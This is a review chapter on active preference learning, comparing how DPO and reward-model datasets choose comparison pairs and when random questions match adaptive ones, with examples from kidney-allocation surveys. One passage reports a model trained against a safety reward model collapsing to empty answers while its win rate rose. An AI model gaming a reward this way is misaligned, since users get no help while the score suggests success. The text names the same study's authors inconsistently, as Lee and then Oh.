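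The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each dataset and tested it on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general answer quality. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's average scores out of 5 for the preferred and rejected answers.

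| Rule | Answers labelled per prompt | Judge's scores | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 and 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback procedure | 4 | 4.7 and 3.8 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.5 and 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 and 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.9 and 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
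| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.9 and 4.7 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 and 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 and 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With DPO, the results closely follow the difference between the judge's two scores. Every rule with an average difference below 1 point gained less than 0.05, and every rule with a difference above 1.5 gained more than 0.1. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers but compared them with other excellent answers, and they did worse than random selection.

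The selection rules rank differently for the reward model. InfoMax, which gained least with DPO, scored within 0.015 of DRTS here, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, was by far the worst for the reward model. Evidently, a dataset that trains a good language model can be a poor record of the judge's general preferences.

The claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data also applies mainly to DPO. DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback procedure or the three older active rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of only a third.

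Some of the numbers in the table may be too high. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the pair selection and training with five random seeds, keeping the answers and the judge's scores fixed, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained an average of 0.114 and 0.101 with DPO, more than double the gain from random selection. For the reward model, the two rules averaged 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as random selection's 0.278 in the table. The evidence that these rules improve DPO is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve reward models.

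More than half of DRTS's total gain with DPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality in which a language model compares the answers. Another language model labelled the training pairs, so some of that gain could reflect biases that the two models share. Shared biases can't explain all of the total gain, because truthfulness also rose by 0.143, compared with 0.056 for random selection.

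DeltaQwen did best with DPO, even though it asks for no comparisons. Its advantage came from its AlpacaEval 2 scores, and it did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods, IPO and SimPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB were among the best rules with all three methods. But random selection also did well with IPO and SimPO once it had enough data, so the number of comparisons saved by choosing them actively depends on the training method.

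Using fewer labels did not reduce the amount of computing. Thirty models each answered every prompt, and the study used about 200,000 hours of GPU time in total, including failed and preliminary experiments. Using only the five largest and five smallest models gave results competitive with the full pool. Using only the 15 largest did substantially worse, so the learner seems to need some bad answers to choose from.

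### A study where random selection held up

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the model being trained writes all the candidate answers. Reward models or GPT-5 family models supplied the labels.

The experiments compared random selection with one active method. This method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO reward. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

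Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. Oh and colleagues report average win rates for 27 combinations of model, judge and dataset. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. With GPT-5 as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter model, random selection won 54.7% of comparisons and active selection won 49.0%, which was slightly worse than no training.

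A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra three minutes are a long delay if a reward model can label a whole batch in seconds. They matter much less with human labelers, who would need about an hour to label 64 pairs at a minute each, so the delay would add less than 5% to their labeling time.

Oh and colleagues also tested general ability on seven standard benchmarks, because a model can score well with a judge while getting worse at everything else. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from a reward model that scores safety. Its test answers averaged 206 characters at first, but after 500 steps all 16 were empty. Its win rate rose throughout, to over 70%, because an empty answer can't be harmful and the judge didn't penalize it.

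Active selection may have prevented some of these collapses. In the harmlessness task with two of the judges, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points under random selection, because some runs collapsed completely. Under active selection, it fell by less than half a point or rose slightly. But in the UltraFeedback task with another judge, Gemma lost more than 9 points on average with either method, and one combination of model and judge had a large loss only with active selection. With three seeds per condition, a single collapsed run can produce a large average loss, so it is far from certain that active selection protects against collapse.

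### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Melikidze and colleagues also found that established active rules did worse than random selection with DPO, and that only the rules that selected comparisons with large gaps did better. The studies still conflict on whether selecting for large gaps helps, since the method Oh and colleagues tested also selects for them.

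The variety of the candidate answers probably explains part of it. Thirty models of very different sizes produce answers that range from excellent to useless, so a selection rule has a lot to choose from. Several answers from one model are likely to be closer in quality. The poor results from the 15 largest models support this explanation, because those answers also lacked variety.

The two groups also measured gaps differently. DRTS and DeltaUCB use an ensemble built on a reward model already trained on a large amount of other preference data. The method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the DPO reward of the model being trained. At the start, that model is identical to its reference, so every answer has a reward of zero and the gaps contain no information. Later, a large gap means that training has already pushed the model strongly toward one answer, which may be right or wrong.

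The two studies also measured success differently. Melikidze and colleagues averaged four tests, while Oh and colleagues looked at win rates and general ability separately and found that the two could move in opposite directions. In the harmlessness task with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate and active selection had the higher benchmark accuracy for all three models. Averaging the two measures could have made either method look better, depending on how they were weighted.

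Model size is a less likely explanation, since 7 billion and 8 billion parameters are nearly the same. A direct test would be to apply DRTS to answers from a single model, or the method of Oh and colleagues to the pool of 30, but neither study did this.

### Optimal design and the case for near-ties

Survey designers can calculate the value of a question because their reward function is a weighted sum. Researchers can do the same for text by freezing a language model, using the list of numbers it produces as features, and learning only the final weights. The D-optimal criterion then works much as it does for a survey.

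Zhao and Jun (2026) describe several such methods in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Mukherjee and colleagues decide in advance how to allocate questions, as in a traditional survey. Liu and colleagues also account for differences in the labellers' expertise, and Kveton and colleagues adapt the D-optimal criterion to DPO.

Zhao and Jun object that these criteria consider only how uncertain the learner is about a difference in reward, and not whether that uncertainty matters. Suppose the learner has three candidate pairs and wants to know which answer is better in each:

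| Pair | Estimated difference in reward | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| L | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pair K has the widest margin, so a rule that only reduces uncertainty would ask about it. But the true difference lies between 1 and 5, so the learner already knows the winner. A rule that simply asks about the closest pair would choose M, where there is little uncertainty left to remove. Zhao and Jun's practical rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin:

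remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

It asks about L, which has the highest value. The rule favours near-ties, but only those that the learner can't yet decide.

Their more theoretical algorithm comes with a guarantee that adapts to the problem. Previous guarantees cover the worst case, so they can't show that a problem with mostly easy pairs needs fewer labels. Zhao and Jun give an example with d independent pairs, in which one pair has a small reward difference ε and all the others have a difference of 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels needed to get every pair right are

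widest margin first: d / ε²

remaining uncertainty first: d + 1/ε²

With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200. Asking about the widest margin spreads the labels almost evenly over all the pairs, while the practical rule stops asking about the 99 easy pairs once their winners are clear.

Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can do much better than the main term in their theoretical algorithm's guarantee. The constant in this comparison is about 3 if the largest reward difference is 3, and about 19 if it is 5. The full guarantee has other terms, including one for an initial round of questions. It also requires the learner to ask every question from the main rounds twice, because the statistics at the end assume earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. A human teacher would find that tedious and might repeat the same mistakes.

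One test of the practical rule used recorded human comparisons from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers. A frozen 2-billion-parameter model supplied the features, and the learner received labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly after that, while picking the closest pairs started slowly and nearly caught up.

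The advantage was smaller in a more practical test, in which the learned reward picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models judged the choices. On average, the new rule did better than every alternative, but some of the differences could be due to chance, and the gains over D-optimal design were among the smaller ones.

### The case for large gaps

The main argument against training on near-ties is that their labels are unreliable. If two answers differ in reward by only 0.2, the logistic answer model predicts that 45% of the labels would train a language model towards the worse answer. Melikidze and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, saying that a large gap provides a clearer signal than a choice between two good answers.

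In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to avoid prompts whose answers are all similar. They generate five answers to a prompt, use a reward model to estimate the chance that each would beat each of the others, and calculate the variance of these chances. The variance is zero if all five answers are equally good and can't exceed 0.25.

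A DPO update for a prompt is provably no larger than a constant times the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth halves the limit. Low-variance prompts can therefore produce only small updates, but high-variance prompts may also produce small ones, because the bound is only an upper limit.

In their experiments, models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually did better than models trained on a random half, though sometimes only slightly. With UltraFeedback prompts, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, of 36.2% when trained on the high-variance half and 34.9% when trained on a random half. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the rates were 36.2% and 33.6%. With another model and UltraFeedback prompts, the difference was only 0.2 points.

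As in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a small selected set did better than a much larger one. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, with the dataset's own labels, gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on the full dataset.

A prompt with a larger maximum reward gap can have lower variance. Suppose one prompt has five answers with rewards of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another has five with rewards of 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The first has the larger maximum gap, but the second has the higher variance (0.12 versus 0.09) because more of its pairs have a clear winner. Guo and colleagues found that choosing prompts by variance beat choosing them by the largest gap with all three reward models and both datasets they tried. In one typical case, the unadjusted win rates were 40.9% for variance and 38.9% for the largest gap.

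A large gap in a reward model's scores can also be useless if the language model has already learned the preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues make this objection in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* to methods that select pairs only by that gap. Suppose two pairs have winners that are equally clear to the judge, but the language model already gives the first winner a 95% chance and the second a 50% chance. The factor that scales the DPO update is then 0.05 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

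Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each pair would change the current model, and they choose prompts before generating most of the answers. They report that this cuts the computation needed to about a third for three models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, without making the results worse.

The two sides of the dispute are partly talking about different gaps between the answers in a pair. Zhao and Jun look for pairs where the learner's own estimate of the difference is small and uncertain. Melikidze and colleagues found that the pairs that train a language model well have a large difference in the judge's scores. A pair can meet both conditions if one answer is clearly better but the language model hasn't learned to favour it. Zhang and colleagues' argument suggests that such pairs are the most useful for DPO.

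The best choice of comparisons also depends on what the labels are for. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that gets every comparison right, including the close ones, so its training data must include some close ones. In DPO, a close comparison mostly trains the language model, on a noisy label, to prefer one acceptable answer over another. InfoMax did well for reward models and badly for DPO, which fits this explanation. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

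### Who gave the labels

None of these five studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people to label the pairs it selected. Zhao and Jun used human labels from an existing dataset, so the learner could choose only pairs that people had already labelled. In the other four, the labels came from reward models, LLM judges or the dataset itself. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset as synthetic, with scores from a language model.

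*ActiveUltraFeedback* used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as its judge, which scored each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. Each score was weighted by the probabilities the judge assigned to the numbers 1 to 5, so 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5 produced a score of 4.4. The answer with the higher average score counted as preferred. Using probabilities eliminated ties, which had affected 14.7% of pairs when the judge gave only whole numbers.

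A fractional score can separate two answers that a person would call equal, but the difference may not be meaningful. On a set of answers that people had also compared, the language model judge agreed with them 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, because people also disagree with one another. Still, a dataset labelled this way records the language model's preferences, which only partly match people's.

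Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee useful labels either. A smaller reward model scored higher than the Qwen judge on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments, language models trained on its labels were significantly worse. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the weakest judge led to some of the highest win rates and some of the worst losses of ability.

We can therefore only infer how much human effort these methods would save. If each comparison took a person one minute, using 10,000 pairs instead of 60,000 would save more than 800 hours. But an LLM judge needs the same time for every pair of similar length, while people get tired and answer near-ties slowly and inconsistently. Rules that choose pairs with large gaps might save people more time than the number of labels suggests, and rules that choose near-ties might save less. Testing this would require timing people as they label pairs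 chosen by different rules. Melikidze and colleagues list an interface for collecting human labels as future work.

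## When adaptive selection does no better than random questions

Random questions held up well against active selection in one of the language-model studies, and can do so in much simpler settings. Active selection's failures share a cause. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that an active learner uses its model both to interpret answers and to choose questions, so a wrong model makes it collect worse data as well as misread it, whereas with random questions a wrong model affects only the interpretation.

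In one experiment, the true relationship is the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², but the learner fits a straight line. Suppose x runs from 0 to 4. The two ends are the best places to measure a straight line, so the active learner keeps querying there. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the learner fits a flat line at y = 1, although the curve reaches 3 in the middle. Random points would lead to a flat line at about 2.3, which is also wrong but has only a sixth of the average squared error. More answers don't help the active learner, because they come from the same two places.

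### Two active methods against random questions

Keswani and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in comparison questions. In their 2024 simulations, each teacher scores options by 3 to 15 features, usually with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The learner asks 5 to 50 questions, fits a weighted sum to the answers and predicts the answers to 1,000 new comparisons. They averaged the results over 50 teachers.

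In each round, each active method draws 1,000 random pairs and chooses one to ask about. The boundary method fits weights to the answers so far and picks the pair closest to a tie. The Bayesian method, BALD, picks the pair with the highest information gain. The baseline asks about a random pair.

| Simulated teacher | Bayesian method against random | Boundary method against random |
|---|---|---|
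| Stable weighted sum, no noise | Better | Better |
| Changes preferences early, 5 features | Often better soon after the change | Slower to recover |
| Changes preferences late, 10 features | Often similar or worse | Often similar or worse |
| Decision tree, few features | Similar or worse | Similar or worse |
| Weighted sum with a few interactions | Better | Better |
| Many features hidden from the learner | About the same | About the same |
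| Noise in single answers | Better, even with a lot of noise | Better only with little noise |
| Noise in the preferences | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |

All these teachers were computer programs, so the simulations show what can go wrong but not how often it goes wrong with people. Keswani and colleagues say that finding out would require people to answer both actively selected and random questions.

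### Teachers who change their minds

The simulated teachers changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some kept only their most important feature, and others kept one picked at random. A third group started with one feature and later used all of them, and a fourth switched to entirely new weights.

When teachers with five features kept only their main one after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random selection within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method beat random selection in the rest of the run, and they sometimes did worse. When the change was smaller, with teachers going from using all their features to their top four, both active methods recovered well and beat random selection.

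Keswani and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to the active methods' dependence on earlier answers. Near-ties are also poor questions for detecting a change. Suppose a teacher used to give a patient 0.5 points per dependent and 0.2 per year of waiting, but no longer cares about dependents. Under the old weights, a patient with two dependents ties with one who has waited five years. Choosing the patient who has waited longer is only about 1.5 times as likely under the new weights as under the old. If the other patient had four dependents, the same choice would be 2.7 times as likely. Random questions include more pairs like the second, where the old weights give a fairly confident prediction that can turn out wrong.

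Studies of people suggest that preferences do shift, though not necessarily this abruptly. Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that misclicks explain the changed answers in their second kidney study. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time.

In the larger 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also grouped the 404 participants by how stable their answers and models were. Two of the groups, totaling 196 people, tended to rely on fewer features over time, much like the simulated teachers who simplified their preferences.

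Another 153 people had unstable answers and unstable models. Neural networks trained on these people's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often than networks trained for the most stable group. For three of the four sessions used for training, the error also grew significantly as participants answered more questions afterwards.

Some of this instability may come from fitting the models. Sixty inconsistent answers about eight features don't determine the weights precisely, so two models can differ even if the person hasn't changed. The changes also took place over days, so they matter less for a ten-question survey that takes minutes than for a system that uses someone's preferences long after asking about them. Neither kidney study chose its questions adaptively, so we still don't know how well active learning works when people's preferences shift.

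One remedy is to repeat some questions. The 2025 study showed six pairs twice in every session, which took 12 of the 60 questions. A single changed answer means little, because people changed 13% of their answers on divisive pairs. Three changed answers in a row would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, if the errors are independent. Repeated questions don't reveal why an answer changed, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

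Once the learner detects a change in the teacher, it can give older answers less weight. The 2024 paper suggests weights inversely proportional to an answer's age, but does not test them. If the teacher hasn't changed, these weights would make 50 answers count for only as much as 4.5 new ones. It therefore seems better to look for a change first than to discount every teacher's older answers.

### The wrong kind of reward function

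A doctor might give priority to any patient who has waited more than five years and ignore the exact number of years. That rule is a small decision tree, and no weighted sum reproduces it. The 2024 simulations included teachers who used shallow trees while the learner assumed a weighted sum. Both active methods performed about the same as random selection or worse when there were few features, but the Bayesian method did slightly better after 30 questions when there were many.

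Keswani and colleagues also simulated teachers for whom one feature changed the importance of another, such as a teacher who cares more about dependents if the patient is young. Active learning still helped when there were few of these interactions compared with the number of features, but accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew. In a third test, the teachers used features that the learner couldn't see. As more features were hidden, every method became less accurate and the advantage of active learning shrank.

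One remedy is a richer model. With eight features, adding an interaction for every pair would raise the number of weights from 8 to 36, so the learner would need more answers or a penalty that keeps unneeded weights near zero. Keswani and colleagues suggest such a penalty as future work, along with a Bayesian method that considers both weighted sums and trees. The best evidence from people that a richer model helps is the mini-golf study, in which a flexible Gaussian process predicted choices better than a weighted sum. But a richer model can't make up for a missing feature, so someone has to find out what else the teacher is considering, for instance by asking them how they decide.

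Another option is to keep the simple model but ask more representative questions. Tang and colleagues do this by changing the scoring rule:

score = information gain × (1 − λ × mismatch after / mismatch before)

The mismatch measures how much the chosen questions differ from the cases in which people will use the model. "Before" and "after" refer to adding the candidate question, and λ sets the weight given to representativeness. In the curve experiment, this rule gave better predictions than information gain alone or random selection.

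A second version did better still. It also favours questions where the current prediction seems far from the best prediction the wrong model could make, because correcting the prediction there can offset some of the model's built-in error. This version had the lowest error in two further experiments, on locating sound sources and timing blood samples. Its questions were also the least representative, so representativeness alone can't explain the lower error.

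None of these experiments involved preferences. A simpler way to make an adaptive questionnaire more representative would be to mix in some random questions, but Tang and colleagues did not test that. The case for it rests mainly on the reasoning above, and a survey team would have to choose the proportion by trial and error.

### Noise in the answer and noise in the preference

Keswani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Response noise arises when the teacher compares two totals, especially if they are close. Preference noise is variation in the teacher's weights, so that dependents matter more in one question than in the next. The Bayesian method beat random selection even with high response noise, but neither active method had a clear advantage at almost every level of preference noise.

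Preference noise is harder to deal with, as an example shows. Suppose a teacher gives 0.5 points per dependent and 0.2 per year, so one extra dependent beats one extra year by 0.3 points. The table shows how often the teacher gives the answer that matches their average weights when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per answer or 0.3 points per weight.

| Question | Response noise | Preference noise |
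|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent against 1 year | 62% | 76% |
| 5 dependents against 5 years | 93% | 76% |

When the noise is in the teacher's responses, a learner can get a clearer answer by asking about options that differ more. This doesn't help when the noise is in the teacher's preferences, because larger differences between the options increase the error in the same proportion as the gap in value.

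The simulations probably exaggerate the contrast between preference noise and response noise. Both use a parameter σ, but when features range from 1 to 10, the same σ shifts the difference between two random options about four times as much under preference noise as under response noise. A fairer test would set the two noise levels so that the teacher's answers change equally often. Human data don't yet show which kind is more common, since answers should change more often on close pairs under both.

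An explicit noise model seems to help with response noise. As response noise grew, the Bayesian method, which has such a model, kept its advantage over random selection, while the boundary method, which has none, lost it. In the wine survey described earlier, the benefits were less certain when the polyhedral method allowed for errors. To handle preference noise, a learner would need to estimate how much the weights vary as well as their average. Keswani and colleagues did not test a model that does this.

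### Questions that the model can't learn from

Random errors average out over many answers, but some examples stay hard for a model no matter how many similar ones it sees. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports that active learning kept choosing such examples in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. The experiments combined eight active methods, including BALD, with five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 examples. Active learning did not consistently beat random selection, and was sometimes worse.

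To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded how confident each model was in the correct answer as training went on. For some groups of examples, confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required reading text in the photograph or knowing what a symbol meant, which the models could not do. The researchers call these examples collective outliers because they form clusters rather than occurring as isolated mistakes. The active methods preferred them because the models remained uncertain about them. BALD relies on each answer settling the disagreement within the model, but answers to these questions often failed to do so.

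When the researchers removed these outliers from the pool, active learning needed fewer examples. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the problem, but removing them isn't yet a practical remedy, because the researchers identified them using correct answers that a learner would not have in advance. A learner could instead stop choosing from a group of questions if several answers haven't improved its predictions about that group.

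Preference data may contain similar traps. A reward model that can't check facts might stay uncertain about pairs of answers that differ only in whether a date is correct. But a learner should be careful about dropping hard comparisons. In kidney allocation, these may be the cases where people most need help, and low confidence may mean the model lacks a feature.

Later work has not solved the general problem. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Snijders, Kiela and Margatina in which active learning failed to beat random selection when the data came from a different source. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language researchers, reports progress on individual problems but warns that a method chosen in advance can still do worse than random selection, because the results depend on many details.

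### Data that suits only the model that chose it

A team may collect preference comparisons using one reward model and train a larger one on them a year later. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested this kind of reuse by selecting training examples with one model and then training a successor on them. The successor did not consistently do better than one trained on randomly selected data. The benefits of active learning also varied between models and tasks, and a team with a limited budget usually can't try several methods before choosing one.

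The kidney example suggests how this could happen with comparisons. A learner that assumes a weighted sum may select mostly pairs that are close to a tie under its own weights, because those answers help refine the weights. But fitting a decision tree requires evidence about whether priority jumps after five years of waiting, and the dataset may have few pairs of otherwise similar patients on opposite sides of that threshold.

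The 2025 survey lists work from 2022 and 2023 that made progress on this dependence between data and model. When collecting preference data, it is sensible to include some random questions and record how the learner chose each of the others. A later team could then check whether its new model does better with the full dataset than with an equal number of answers to random questions.

### Poor choices at the start

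Before the first answer, the learner has no information from the teacher to guide its choice of question, a situation known as a cold start. If it picks an odd question and misreads the answer, its next choice will be poor too. Early mistakes in polyhedral surveys do lasting damage for much the same reason. In image classification, *Making Your First Choice* (2022) found that existing active methods made worse first selections than random selection did. A method designed to pick a varied first set did much better than both.

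*Cold-Start Active Preference Learning* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) deals with the same problem for comparisons. The learner first uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the options differ most. Among countries, for example, income and life expectancy tend to rise together, so this direction may run roughly from worse-off to better-off countries. The learner ranks the options along it, labels pairs according to the ranking, and trains on those labels before asking anyone a question.

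Before asking any questions, the method predicted 79% to 87% of comparisons correctly on five datasets. It then chose 50 to 800 questions by predictive uncertainty and put them to a simulated teacher that gave noisy answers. On average over 40 runs, it did better on every dataset than learners that started from scratch, whether they chose questions actively or at random.

This shows the value of a good start more clearly than the value of active questions, because the study did not test random questions with the same start. The method also needs options with a natural overall direction. In the kidney studies, the researchers drew most features independently, so the direction of greatest difference would not indicate who should get the kidney. Even where such a direction exists, the analysis doesn't show which end people prefer.

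Active selection can beat random selection even from a cold start. *Active Learning via Classifier Impact and Greedy Selection for Interactive Image Retrieval* (2024) reports that one active method did so in a small artificial test, starting with only seven labelled examples. Asking a few random questions first, as Houlsby and colleagues suggest, is still an easy precaution. Answers from other people can also provide a starting point, but they are a poor substitute for the teacher's own. In the 2025 kidney study, a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers predicted individuals less accurately than networks trained on each person separately. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also found that individual models beat group models on kidney decisions.

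### Checking against random questions

A learner's accuracy can't be measured on the questions it selected. It selects questions whose answers are hard to predict, so it may get half of them wrong even when it predicts ordinary comparisons well. Researchers need a separate set of random questions that aren't used in training. Fayazbakhsh and colleagues used 20,000 such pairs for each dataset, which is easy with simulated teachers.

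When the teachers are people, these test questions add to their burden. If the learner predicts 80% of a teacher's answers correctly, twenty random test questions would measure its accuracy only to within about 18 percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell whether active learning helped. But if 200 respondents answer five test questions each, the average is accurate to within about 2.5 points. A survey team can therefore check a method across a group with far fewer questions per person than it would need to check the method for one person.

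The team also needs a comparison group to see whether adapting the questions was worthwhile. Half the respondents could get random training questions, while everyone answers the same kind of test questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest another baseline, a fixed list of questions that proved informative for earlier respondents.

The test pairs should resemble the decisions people will use the model for. If a hospital only needs help choosing between patients with similar claims, a high score on random pairs could be misleading, because many of those pairs would be easy.
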